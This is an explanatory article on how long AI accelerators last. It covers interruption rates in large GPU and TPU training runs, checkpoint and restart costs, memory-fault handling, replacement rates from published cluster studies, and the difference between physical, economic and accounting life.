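# How long AI accelerators last: failure rates, service life and obsolescence

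## What does it mean for an AI accelerator to fail, wear out or become obsolete?

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic in artificial intelligence (AI) models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Companies use them to train models, by adjusting their internal numbers to improve their output, and then to run the finished models for users. The term "accelerator" also covers the chip's board and memory.

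People who ask how long an accelerator lasts may want different numbers. An engineer in charge of a training job wants to know how many hours it will run before something stops it, while the company's accountant wants to know how many years to spread the purchase price over. Both may call their figure the chip's life, and much of the argument about AI hardware comes from comparing the two.

### Inside an AI server

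Accelerators work in servers, where most of the other parts supply, connect or cool them. The DGX B300, a current eight-GPU server from NVIDIA, weighs up to 168 kg and draws 14.5 kilowatts, or about 1.8 kilowatts per GPU. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor in the same package. This placement makes the memory fast, but it also prevents a technician from replacing a faulty stack as they could replace the memory in an ordinary computer. A stack that is beyond repair therefore takes a working processor out of service too.

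Switch chips connect the eight GPUs through NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection, and eight network cards link the server to the rest of the cluster. Two ordinary processors run the operating system, ten drives store data and fans remove heat. The server has twelve power supplies and needs only six, so it keeps running if one fails, but it has no spare GPU.

Newer designs connect more chips together. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes the GB200 rack, in which a single NVLink network connects 72 GPUs on 18 trays. The GPUs and CPUs are liquid-cooled, and everything else in the rack is air-cooled.

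A large training job spreads one model over thousands of accelerators. At each step, the accelerators each process a share of the data, exchange results and update the model before the next step begins. If one drops out, the exchange cannot finish and the others wait. According to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), every accelerator in a job on Meta's clusters must then return to the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state, and rebuild its connections to the others. So a bad cable can idle thousands of healthy GPUs for minutes. The paper proposes splitting the job into groups of several thousand GPUs and restarting only the group with the fault while the rest keep training. A failure is less disruptive when running a finished model, because each copy of the model needs far fewer chips and the other copies keep answering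 requests.

### Four events that people call failure

Engineers use "failure" to mean a logged error, an interruption, a fault that needs a reset or repair, or a fault that needs a new part. A single memory fault can go through all of these stages.

A GPU failure first appears as a line in a log, where NVIDIA's driver records faults under numbers called Xid codes. Many of these faults require little or no action. NVIDIA's *GPU Node Triage* classes code 45 as information that staff can usually ignore, while code 79, for a GPU that has "fallen off the bus", requires staff to take all work off the server and call the vendor. HBM corrects a single flipped bit by itself, but if two bits flip in the same small block, it can't correct them and the data in that block is lost.

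The program that needed the data then crashes, which makes the event an interruption. If the chip has contained the error, the operator can restart the program on the same GPU, and other programs on the machine can keep running. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) calls such cases hardware-operable failures, meaning that the job stops but can resume on the same hardware without a reset, repair or replacement. It cites a report on 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, where a restart on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a study of a 256-GPU cluster, where restarting the processes was enough for 73%. These shares differ too much for either to be a safe conversion factor for another cluster.

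The next stage is a reset or repair. The GPU can swap a faulty row of memory for a spare one without anyone opening the server. The repair takes effect after a reset and, according to NVIDIA's *Row Remapping*, lasts for the rest of the GPU's life. The chip sets a failure flag only if the spare rows run out or a remapping fails in some other way. NVIDIA's *RMA Policy* (return merchandise authorization) makes the GPU eligible for replacement once a diagnostic test confirms the flag. A confirmed flag marks a permanent failure, the only one of these events that removes an accelerator from the stock.

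Published studies do not always follow these distinctions. Kim and colleagues use "fatal failure" for anything that needs a reset, a repair or a replacement, even if the GPU works again after a reset. Some faults are also never logged, such as silent data corruption, in which a chip returns wrong numbers and reports no error. Salpekar and colleagues had 37 interruptions from corrupted or impossible numbers during a job on about 32,000 GPUs, and traced them all to seven servers, in some cases after days of searching. The number of failures in that job therefore depends on whether one counts interruptions or faulty servers.

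### Hazard, survival and the 50,000-hour figure

The mathematics for such counts is old. Insurers in the nineteenth century used it to price policies on ships and lives, as NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, recalls. The survival curve, S(t), is the share of units still working at age t. The hazard rate, h(t), is the chance per unit of time that a unit still working at age t fails; units that have already failed no longer count. Either one determines the other. Add up the hazard from age zero to age t, call the total H(t), and

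S(t) = e^(−H(t)).

If the hazard stays at one value λ throughout, this becomes S(t) = e^(−λt), and the average time to failure is 1/λ.

Strictly, a hazard rate applies only to things that fail once. A server that crashes, restarts and crashes again has a rate of occurrence of failures instead, usually summarized as the mean time between failures (MTBF), which is total running time divided by the number of failures. Texas Instruments' *Reliability terminology* uses MTBF for repairable systems and "mean time to fail" for the rest. MTBF therefore applies to interruptions, and mean time to fail applies to permanent failures.

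For NVIDIA's H100, the research group Epoch AI puts the figure at 50,000 hours. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* derives it from a Meta training run with 419 unplanned interruptions on 16,384 GPUs in 54 days. A year has 8,760 hours, so

8,760 ÷ 50,000 ≈ 0.175 events per chip-year,

or 17 to 18 events a year among a hundred chips. Rates add up across a cluster. At 16,384 GPUs an event arrives about every three hours, and at 100,000 GPUs every half hour. If the events are independent, a job on 1,000 GPUs has a 62% chance of getting through a day untouched. On 16,384 GPUs the chance is about one in 2,600.

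The 419 events were interruptions, and they included software bugs, network faults and faults in GPUs that immediately returned to service. The average of 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years, between interruptions per GPU is therefore not the lifespan of an H100. Epoch AI's wording, that a GPU "fails" about once in six years, makes it easy to mistake the figure for one.

The run also lasted only 54 days, so its failure rate applies to chips of the age they were then and can't show how often they would fail in year six. If one in a thousand thirty-year-olds dies each year, their "mean time between failures" is a thousand years, even though none of them will live that long.

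Even under the worst assumption, that every one of these events destroyed a chip and the failure rate stayed constant, 5.7 years would not be a typical lifespan. About 16% of the chips would have failed after one year and half after four, while 37% would still be running at 5.7 years and 17% at ten. With a constant failure rate, a chip that has survived five years is exactly as likely to fail the next day as a new one.

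### Early defects, a flat middle and wear-out

Real hazard rates change with age. In the standard model, the bathtub curve, the rate starts high, drops, stays level for a long time and then rises.

Failures in the first stretch come from defects that the factory tests missed. IEEE's *Early Life* attributes these defects to wafer processing, assembly or handling, and their development into faults to the stress of operation. According to NIST, this period typically lasts from several weeks to a few months. The level stretch that follows is the only part of the curve where a constant λ, and hence a single MTBF, properly describes the hazard. In the last stretch, the materials wear out. For instance, current slowly moves metal atoms out of the chip's wiring, and repeated heating and cooling cracks solder joints.

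How sharply the curve turns up makes a large difference to a fleet. Engineers often describe the curve with the Weibull distribution, S(t) = e^(−(t/α)^γ), where α sets the time scale and γ the shape. The hazard falls with age if γ is below 1, stays constant if γ equals 1 and rises if γ is above 1. The two imaginary fleets below both have an α of eight years and differ only in γ.

| Age | Still working, constant hazard (γ = 1) | Still working, rising hazard (γ = 4) |
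|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 78% | 99.6% |
| 5 years | 54% | 86% |
| 8 years | 37% | 37% |
| 10 years | 29% | 9% |

Almost none of the second fleet has failed after two years, but nearly all of it has by year ten. An observer who stopped counting at year two could not predict this from the data. Statisticians call such data censored because observation ends while most units are still working, so their ages at failure are unknown. Observing more chips does not solve the problem if all of them are young. Texas Instruments says that manufacturers rarely have enough early and late failures to draw a real bathtub curve for a product, and that they use the shape mainly as an illustration.

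### Physical, economic and accounting life

Wear-out limits an accelerator's physical life, which is the time until it fails permanently. IVSC's *IVS (effective 31 January 2028) Exposure Draft* (2026), a draft of the international standards for professional valuers, defines physical life slightly more broadly, as the time until an asset is worn out or beyond economic repair, assuming routine maintenance.

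An accelerator's economic life ends when running it earns less than it costs, or less than a replacement would earn in its place. This can happen even when nothing is wrong with the chip. The valuers' draft uses the term "functional obsolescence" when a newer design is cheaper to buy or run for the same work, and "economic obsolescence" when the cause is external, such as a glut of computing power that pushes down its price.

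In accounting, useful life is a forecast. The IFRS Foundation's *International Accounting Standard 16 Property, Plant and Equipment* defines it as the period over which a company expects to have an asset available for use. ACT Wiki's *Useful life* explains that managers consider expected usage, wear and tear, technical or commercial obsolescence and any legal limits. Auditors review the resulting estimate.

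Straight-line depreciation spreads an asset's cost, minus any expected resale value, evenly over the years of its useful life. In an example from *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026), the yearly depreciation expense on a $40,000 chip is $10,000 if the owner assumes four years of use and $5,000 if the owner assumes eight.

Suppose an owner buys one such chip for $40,000 at the start of 2027. The owner assumes a useful life of five years and no resale value, and so records $8,000 of depreciation a year until the end of 2031. These five years are the chip's accounting life. Its economic life is seven years, because it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost until the end of 2033. Its physical life is nine years, because if left switched on it would run until a solder joint cracked at the end of 2035.

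A chip's economic, accounting and physical lives can each change without changing the others. If the owner has no spare electricity and, by the end of 2030, a new accelerator can earn far more from the same 1.8 kilowatts, the old chip's economic life is four years. It still works perfectly, and $8,000 of its cost is still on the books. If managers had depreciated the chip over eight years instead of five, reported profits would have been higher at first, but the chip would not have run any longer. If its memory had failed beyond repair in 2028, its physical life would have been under two years, with no effect on what other chips of the same age could earn.

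The owner might also sell it in 2030 to a company with cheap power and empty racks. Useful life covers only the present owner's use, whereas the accounting standard's economic life also includes use by later owners, according to ACT Wiki's *Economic life*. A chip that leaves one company's data centre may therefore still be part of the world's installed stock. If the first owner scraps it instead, the stock shrinks by one working accelerator, and the crack that would have formed in 2035 is never counted in failure statistics.

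## How often do accelerators interrupt large training runs?

The 50,000-hour figure for the H100 comes from Meta's training of the language model Llama 3 405B, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes. The H100 is no longer new, but few operators have published such a complete list of what stopped a job, and later papers on cluster reliability still cite Meta's.

### The Llama 3 run

Over 54 days, the job on 16,384 H100s stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these, for instance to update firmware. The other 419 were unexpected. Automation dealt with nearly all of them, and staff had to do significant manual work only three times. The job still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. Even if the stops account for all the lost time, the average loss was less than 17 minutes per stop.

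Faulty GPUs caused the most interruptions in Meta's table (148), followed by HBM (72) and software bugs (54). The table gives the share for faulty GPUs as 30.1%, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%, so one of these numbers is wrong. The counts add up to exactly 419, while the percentages add up to only about 95%, which suggests that the count is right. However, a count of 126 would match both the 30.1% and the statement in Meta's text that GPU problems caused 58.7% of the interruptions. With 148 faulty GPUs, that second share would be 64%.

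Meta's statement that hardware caused about 78% of the interruptions supports the count of 148. With that count, everything in the table except software bugs, dependencies and network faults adds up to 328 events, or 78.3%. Perhaps someone corrected the count but didn't update some of the percentages. The 30.1% figure has since appeared in other papers, including *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults.

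The run totaled about 2,424 GPU-years, and the 50,000-hour figure corresponds to roughly 0.17 interruptions per GPU-year. Faulty GPUs and HBM together caused 220 interruptions, or 0.09 per GPU-year. With 126 faulty GPUs the rate would be 0.08, so the misprint makes little difference here. These are interruption rates, not replacement rates.

### Meta's larger job

Salpekar and colleagues give the same kind of list for a later, recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues counted 678 unexpected interruptions, at an average of 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day. Assuming eight GPUs per server, the usual number for H100 machines, this comes to

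2.3 × 365 ÷ 8,000 ≈ 0.105 interruptions per GPU-year,

which is 39% less than in the Llama 3 run. The table below applies the same conversion to the main causes. PCIe is the connection between a server's ordinary processors and its GPUs, drives and network cards. A communication timeout is an alarm that goes off when an exchange of data between GPUs hangs.

| Cause | Llama 3: events | Llama 3: per 1,000 GPU-years | 32,000-GPU job: events | 32,000-GPU job: per 1,000 GPU-years |
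|---|---|---|---|---|
| All unexpected interruptions | 419 | 173 | 678 | 105 |
| Faulty GPU (later "GPU compute") | 148 | 61 | 50 | 8 |
| HBM | 72 | 30 | 155 | 24 |
| PCIe device | not listed | – | 122 | 19 |
| Software bug | 54 | 22 | 48 | 7 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 14 | 36 | 6 |
| Host maintenance | 32 | 13 | 42 | 7 |
| Communication timeout | 7 | 3 | 61 | 9 |

Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions in both jobs. HBM failures became the leading cause, at 22.9% of interruptions, even though their rate per GPU-year fell by about a fifth. This happened because the rate of GPU compute faults fell by almost 90%, leaving them at 7.4% of interruptions.

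Some of that drop may reflect a change in how Meta classified failures. PCIe problems were negligible in the earlier version of the job but were the second most common cause of interruptions in the later one. Many involved drives with a firmware bug, but others involved GPUs that reported uncorrectable errors, which Meta might previously have classified as GPU faults. Even if all 122 PCIe events were counted as GPU faults, the rate would be about 27 per 1,000 GPU-years, less than half the earlier 61, so most of the improvement looks real.

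Meta credits the improvement to its work on specific failure modes and the "aggressive isolation" of malfunctioning GPUs, so the chips did not necessarily become more durable. Once staff remove a GPU from a job, it can't interrupt that job again, whether or not it is later repaired.

Memory may become a bigger problem as GPUs carry more of it. Kim and colleagues cite a production study in which H100s with 96 gigabytes of HBM had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as previous-generation A100s with 40 gigabytes. The H100s had 2.4 times the memory, so errors per gigabyte were about a third higher. Each GPU in a DGX B300 has three times as much memory as those H100s.

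### Why larger clusters stop more often

In ordinary synchronous training, where one fault stops the whole job, the interruption rates of all the GPUs add up. With a rate of λ for each of N GPUs, the mean time between interruptions is

M = 1/(Nλ).

Doubling the number of GPUs halves the time between interruptions, even though each GPU is as reliable as before. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) uses this relation to simulate failures in large clusters. The relation also holds for other parts, such as network links. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, cites an estimate that the first link in a 100,000-GPU cluster would fail in under half an hour if each link lasts five years on average (5 × 8,760 hours ÷ 100,000 ≈ 26 minutes).

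At the interruption rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 1,000 GPUs would run for about 83 hours between interruptions, and 32,000 would run for 2.6 hours. Two Meta research clusters, with roughly 24,000 A100s between them, ran about four million jobs in 11 months, most of them small. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026), an infrastructure company's account of a cluster it helps to run, reports that failures on the Meta clusters also became more frequent as jobs got larger.

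The formula assumes that all GPUs are equally likely to fail and that they fail independently, which is only roughly true. *AIReSim* (Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin, 2026) distinguishes random failures, such as a memory bit flipped by a cosmic ray, from systematic ones that recur on the same servers. A small proportion of servers causes most of the systematic failures, so an operator can lower λ for the whole cluster by finding and removing those servers. λ can rise as a cluster grows, because larger clusters need more layers of switches and longer connections, which introduce faults that small clusters don't have.

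The paper by Salpekar and colleagues gives one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. A cluster that size has 12,500 servers, so this means 80 failures a day, or 6.4 per 1,000 servers. That is 2.8 times the rate in the paper's own 32,000-GPU job, which had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At the job's rate, the larger cluster would be interrupted about 29 times a day, or once every 50 minutes. The higher Llama 3 rate gives one interruption every 30 minutes, which matches another estimate that Lablup cites.

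The reason for the difference is unclear. The paper attributes the 18 minutes to estimates in one place and to production data in another. Its full-scale test doesn't show which is right, because the test was short and the team caused the failure on purpose. Planned maintenance can't explain the gap, since adding the planned stops to the Llama 3 count only shortens 30 minutes to 27. Cluster size alone would explain it only if interruptions rose almost with the square of the number of GPUs. It seems more likely that the estimate assumes a higher rate per server, perhaps from machines that Meta had screened less thoroughly. Until Meta explains the figure, 50 minutes is the better-supported number for a well-screened cluster, and 18 minutes is plausible for a less reliable one.

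### Newer clusters and other chips

Interruptions can be very frequent on a new cluster. Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of more than 1,600 recently introduced accelerators, from an unnamed maker, that averaged 5.52 disruptions a day. That is up to 1.3 per accelerator-year, about seven times the Llama 3 rate. Many jobs failed within 5 to 20 minutes, often while still loading data, which suggested that some servers had been faulty before the job began. The team started to test servers before assigning them to jobs and automated much of the diagnosis. By July 2025, a few months after the platform's launch, its best runs on 2,048 accelerators lasted more than 79 hours without an interruption. At the early rate, interruptions on that many accelerators would have come less than three and a half hours apart on average, making a 79-hour run practically impossible.

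Lablup has the most detailed public record for NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100. It covers a cluster of 63 servers with 504 B200 GPUs, where operators recorded 17 failures in 55 days, or 0.22 per GPU-year. With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.36, so the figure is not evidence that the B200 is less reliable than the H100. Lablup also reports that training on 480 GPUs ended abnormally 23 times in 1,294 hours, counting all causes. That is once every 56 hours, or 0.32 times per GPU-year.

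The mix of failures in Lablup's cluster differed from that at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A ByteDance monitoring system covering more than 10,000 GPUs attributed 38.9% of failures to memory errors and 1.7% to NVLink. In Lablup's cluster, NVLink accounted for 29.4% and memory for 11.8%, but those shares represent only five NVLink failures and two memory failures. Lablup's team used a different method, relying mainly on NVIDIA's Xid codes, which don't cover network cards, optical cables or slowed PCIe links. Repeated faults also distort such a small sample. Of the ten failures the team could trace to a particular server and time, three happened on the same server.

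A much larger dataset from ByteDance records many incidents but doesn't clearly show which ones hardware caused. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tabulates about 55,000 incidents from 778,135 training jobs over three months. Errors from CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, make up 36.1%, and GPU memory errors only 0.3%. But the table sorts incidents by symptom, and one symptom can have several causes. The team traced 62 cases of illegal memory access in its largest jobs and found that 41 came from users' code. Another 17.3% of the incidents were restarts by staff to change the code or data. One 1,000-GPU job went through 28 runs in ten days, or about one interruption per GPU-year. This is nearly six times the Llama 3 rate, but it includes manual changes, so it is weak evidence of how often GPUs fail.

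*The Ghost in the Datacenter* attributes some 44,000 failures to a single ByteDance job on 9,600 GPUs, but the count almost certainly covers ByteDance's whole platform, which had a similar total. A single job with that many failures would have averaged 20 an hour for three months, which is hard to reconcile with this job spending up to 97% of its time training.

Published figures for the larger Blackwell systems mostly describe whole jobs. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, August 2025) reported unreliability and downtime from the backplane, the wiring that joins the 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a 21.9-day training run on the newer GB300. The job recovered from interruptions 103 times, about once every five hours, and made useful progress for 77.0% of the time. It took a median of 9.7 minutes to resume. If that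 was typical, waiting to resume took up only about 3% of the run, and most of the lost time had other causes, such as repeated work or a few very long recoveries. *What Comes Next*, an undated article by the cloud company CoreWeave, claims a roughly tenfold improvement in mean time to failure and up to 98% effective training time. CoreWeave is describing its own product, and the two Blackwell sources above report much less reliable operation.

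Google has published less about individual TPUs. Its *Gemini 2.5* report (2025) mentions hardware interruptions "multiple times per hour" during that model's training. The run used multiple pods of 8,960 TPUs each, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026). At Llama 3's per-chip rate, two interruptions an hour would require about 100,000 chips, or 11 pods. Either the run used roughly that many chips, or it had more interruptions per chip than Meta's run on H100s. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* assumes one interruption per chip per year in its simulations.

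All of these counts leave out parts that slow down without stopping, so a cluster with few interruptions can still lose a lot of time. One slow GPU holds up the others at every step, but it may never produce an error message. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had such slowdowns and were delayed by about 35% on average.

### Checkpoints and the cost of a restart

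After an interruption, a synchronous job loses the time it takes to restart and all the work since its last checkpoint. More frequent checkpoints save more of the work, but writing them also takes time. If a save takes δ, the interval between saves is T and the mean time between interruptions is M, the share of time lost is roughly

δ/T + T/(2M).

The first term is the time lost to saving checkpoints, and the second is the time lost to repeating work, since an interruption comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. The total is lowest when T = √(2δM), which engineers call the Young/Daly model.

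A poorly chosen checkpoint interval wastes little time on a small cluster. In Lablup's cluster, saving a checkpoint took about 18 seconds and the mean time between failures (M) was 56.2 hours, so the best interval was 45 minutes. The operators saved every 133.5 minutes during most of the training and lost about 2.2% of their time, instead of the 1.3% they would have lost at the best interval.

Large clusters lose a lot of training time even with the best interval between saves. The lowest possible loss is √(2δ/M), where δ is the time per save and M is the mean time between interruptions. Because M shrinks as 1/N, the loss grows with the square root of the number of GPUs. With the same 18-second saves, it would be 11% at one interruption every 50 minutes and 18% at one every 18 minutes, not counting restart time. Operators of large clusters therefore try to reduce the time lost to each save.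 Wan and colleagues spread backup copies across other machines in the cluster, so that a restarted job didn't have to fetch them from remote storage. This let them save after every training step with less than 0.9% overhead.

Each time a job ended abnormally in Lablup's cluster, it lost an average of 0.98 hours of work, and reloading the data and the checkpoint took another 33 minutes. The total was about an hour and a half out of every 56 hours, or less than 3%. The Llama 3 job stopped every three hours, so it would have lost half its time if each stop had lost it as much time.

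Finding enough working machines is also a problem. Lablup's job needed 60 of the 63 servers, and operators often used the three spares for other work. The median downtime was 1.9 hours when automatic retries restarted the job and 3.3 hours when people did. Once, the retries failed for hours because nobody had renewed the GPU software licences after a hardware replacement.

A common remedy is the warm standby, a server that stays powered on and ready inside the job. In an example from Pattabiraman and colleagues, a job that needs 4,096 servers gets 16 extra ones, which can be swapped in without requesting new machines from the scheduler. Without standbys, finding replacements took up to five minutes in Meta's tests. Standbys don't shorten every part of a restart, though. Salpekar and colleagues found that connecting all the GPUs to one another took 17 seconds at 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds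 at 98,000. The first training step after a restart took several minutes, compared with 20 seconds for a normal one. Altogether, a restart at 100,000 GPUs took up to ten minutes.

### Training through a failure

If a job stops every 18 minutes and takes ten minutes to restart, it trains for only eight of those 18 minutes, or 44% of the time. Meta uses this calculation to argue for restarting only the group of GPUs that contains the fault. The actual share when restarting the whole job would be a little lower, because the calculation ignores work that the job has to repeat.

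Meta tested the new method on 98,000 H100s in four data centre buildings. The GPUs formed 12 groups of 8,192, each with a complete copy of the model. When one group fails, the others detect the failure after a 60-second timeout, drop that group, repeat the unfinished step and continue with 11 groups. Meanwhile, the failed group restarts and copies the current state of the model from a working group. While it catches up, it contributes a gradient of zero, so it adds no change of its own to the model. It still receives the combined changes from the other groups, so all 12 have the same model again at the end of the step.

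Salpekar and colleagues calculate the gain from a total stall of three minutes per failure. In each 18-minute cycle the cluster then trains at full strength for eight minutes, stands still for three and runs with 11 of its 12 groups for seven:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 ≈ 80%.

Their printed formula has 11/18 where 11/12 should be, which would give 68%, but the result of 80% is correct.

However, the 80% figure is a projection. In the test, the cluster stalled for about three minutes when the group failed and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined. The team traced 90 seconds of the stalling to a power-control feature and a software bug, and fixed both, but had not yet repeated the test at full scale. With the measured stalls, the figure would be about 72%.

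The benefit also depends on the doubtful 18 minutes. The table repeats Meta's calculation, with its three-minute stall, for the other two rates.

| Time between interruptions at 100,000 GPUs | Whole job restarts | One group restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes (Meta's estimate) | 44% | 80% |
| 30 minutes (Llama 3 rate) | 67% | 88% |
| 50 minutes (rate of the 32,000-GPU job) | 80% | 93% |

With one interruption every 50 minutes, the gain is 13 percentage points instead of 36, which is still equivalent to 13,000 GPUs in a cluster of 100,000. Changing the number of groups during training could harm the model, so Meta also tested smaller models on 256 GPUs. It found no distinguishable difference in the end result, but nobody has checked this over a full run on 100,000 GPUs.

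Google already trains in a similar way. When some of its TPUs fail, the job continues on the remaining groups at about 97% of its normal speed. According to *Gemini 2.5*, an interruption lasts tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more when jobs had to wait for healthy machines. Jouppi and colleagues describe pods of Ironwood, Google's 2025 TPU, as 9,216 chips in blocks of 64, joined by optical switches that can route around a faulty block. Four jobs of 2,048 chips fit into one pod and leave 16 blocks as spares. During the Gemini 2.5 run, the TPUs spent 93.4% of the time computing, despite several hardware failures an hour. About half of the lost time was spent regrouping the chips, and the other half came from rare cases when regrouping failed.

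## How many accelerators have to be replaced each year?

The most widely repeated figure is 9% a year. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, an article for the hardware news site Tom's Hardware, derived it from interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run, which were stopped jobs rather than replaced chips. Few operators publish how many accelerators they replace. The best public count, from a university supercomputer, is about half a percent a year, but it is based on only six replaced GPUs.

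### How stopped jobs became a 9% failure rate

The 9% figure adds Meta's 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs to its 72 from HBM and scales 54 days up to a year:

(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9.1%.

This figure counts interruptions, so it is not a replacement rate. The 220 interruptions include those caused by GPUs that worked again after a reset, and a GPU that stopped the job three times is counted three times. Repeated faults are common. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) describes a cluster where one server lost contact with a GPU twice in about a month and another did so three times in ten months. An event log shows these as five failures, although only two servers were involved.

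The same calculation gives 3.2% a year for Meta's later 32,000-GPU job, in which GPU compute and HBM faults caused 205 interruptions. Part of the drop comes from isolating bad GPUs sooner, which doesn't reduce the number that break. The 9% figure isn't a firm upper limit, because it excludes GPUs that staff removed before the run began.

Shilov also multiplies the 9% by three to get 27% over three years. Even if 9% were the right rate, about 24% of the original GPUs would have failed by then, because those that fail in the first year can't fail again in the second.

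### How a GPU gets through a memory fault

Memory faults show why so many errors lead to so few replacements. In an application note on the A100 and H100, NVIDIA (2022) describes several defences that a fault must get past before the GPU qualifies for return:

1. The memory stores extra bits with the data, called an error-correcting code (ECC), and uses them to repair a single flipped bit.
2. If the code can't repair the data, the driver stops only the program that was using it, which engineers call containment. Occasionally containment fails, and the whole GPU then needs a reset.
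3. The driver marks the surrounding block of memory, called a page, as unusable. The GPU stays in service with slightly less memory.
4. At the next reset, the GPU swaps the faulty row for a spare one and gets the page back.
5. If the swap fails, the GPU sets the failure flag that can qualify it for return.

An A100 or H100 can remap up to 512 rows in total, but only eight rows with uncorrectable errors in each of its hundreds of memory banks. The GPU sets the flag when a ninth such row fails in one bank, when a row it has already remapped fails again, or when it has used all 512 remappings. A GPU can therefore qualify for return with nearly all its spare rows unused if the faults are concentrated in one bank. Earlier generations had no spare rows of this kind and could only retire faulty pages permanently, up to a maximum of 64.

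Sometimes a GPU fails without going through these steps. In the B200 cluster that *From Detection to Recovery* covers, one GPU remapped 254 rows in 55 days, most of them within about a week. All the remappings were for corrected memory errors, which NVIDIA advises operators to ignore. The operators replaced the GPU after the server stopped recognizing it, but it never reported an Xid code, so a count of error codes would not include this replacement.

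### Six replaced GPUs at Delta

Counting error codes as dead chips would be a far larger mistake in the opposite direction. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports both errors and replacements over 11.7 million GPU-hours on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign that researchers across the United States use. The GPU-years, rates and ranges below follow from the paper's counts.

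| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 448 | 608 |
| Days observed | 895 | 146 |
| GPU-years | 1,099 | 243 |
| Critical errors | 14,821 | 1,821 |
| Uncorrectable memory errors | 34 | 24 |
| GPUs replaced | 4 | 2 |
| Replacement rate per year | 0.36% | 0.82% |
| 95% range for that rate | 0.1–0.9% | 0.1–3.0% |

The four A100s would no longer start. The two H100s had uncorrectable memory errors and failed remappings. Delta's A100s logged about 3,700 critical errors for every GPU that staff replaced. More than half of those errors came from the unit that manages a program's access to memory, where a bug in the user's code can trigger them. Another quarter came from a small control processor on the GPU and usually required a reset or a reboot.

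Six replacements are too few to estimate the rates precisely. The ranges in the table assume that replacements happen independently and at a constant rate, and for the H100 the upper end is about 30 times the lower. The combined rate for both types is 0.45% a year, with a range of 0.2% to 1.0%. The difference between the two types could easily be due to chance. If both had the same true rate, at least two of the six replacements would be H100s about 30% of the time.

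The evidence that H100s have more memory errors than A100s is stronger. Cui and colleagues found 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU-hour on H100s as on A100s. The counts were small (24 and 34 events), so the plausible range is about 1.9 to 5.4 times. Most of the gap reflects the H100's larger memory, and the rest could be chance. The researchers suggest that a lower signalling voltage and the difficulty of cooling more memory stacks may also contribute.

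It also suggests that the H100 has too few spare rows, since the limit of 512 stayed the same while the memory more than doubled. Delta's H100s recorded eight failed remappings, and its A100s recorded none. But all 608 H100s recorded only 16 successful remappings during the study, so no GPU could have run out of spare rows unless it had used nearly all 512 before the study began. Several faults in one bank, or a row that failed again after remapping, would explain the failures better.

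A busier cluster might well replace more GPUs than Delta. Delta's A100s averaged 51% utilization and its H100s 41%, and liquid cooling kept them at about 40 °C and 37 °C on average. The study also begins after Delta's testing period, when critical errors were about ten times as frequent and staff replaced an unstated amount of hardware, so the 0.45% figure leaves out the worst of the early failures. The data cover at most two and a half years, too short a period to show a rise in year five or six.

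The only other replacement these sources link to a specific GPU is that of the B200 with 254 remapped rows. One replacement among 504 GPUs in 55 days works out to 1.3% a year, but the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 7%, so this result doesn't confirm or contradict Delta's rate.

### Downtime and spare machines

A server can be out of service for hours without needing a new GPU. After an H100 at Delta had a double-bit memory error, its server took no new jobs for 19 hours while it waited for a reset. Five days later, another memory error on the same server caused two minutes of downtime.

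Cui and colleagues report an average repair time of 0.88 hours for an A100 server and 2.2 hours for an H100 server. At those repair times, the servers are available 99.4% and 99.3% of the time, or down for about nine and ten minutes a day. These percentages assume that every critical error takes down a server, so the true availability is probably higher.

The paper also simulates a month-long job that needs all 608 H100s at once. To keep such a job running 99.9% of the time, Delta would need 31 spare GPUs, or 5%. On average only about one of the 152 H100 servers is down, but the spares have to cover the rare hours when several are down together. If repairs took five minutes instead of 2.2 hours, 2% would be enough.

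This 5% is spare capacity to fill in for machines that will soon be back, so an operator buys it once rather than replacing 5% of its machines every year. Cui and colleagues estimate that 5% extra capacity for a 1,000-server cluster would cost more than $1 million a month at cloud rental prices.

### Crashed servers and critical errors

IBM's crash rates for Vela, a cluster of A100 servers in its cloud, can be misread as evidence of much heavier GPU losses. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (Gershon, Seelam and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 2% of the servers crashed each month on average over two years, and 5% in the worst case. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Huawei, gives this as "2-5% of nodes" with hardware failures each month, which makes the average and the worst case look like the ends of a normal range. Anyone who mistook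 that range for the share of GPUs lost would conclude that between 22% and 46% of a fleet has to be replaced each year.

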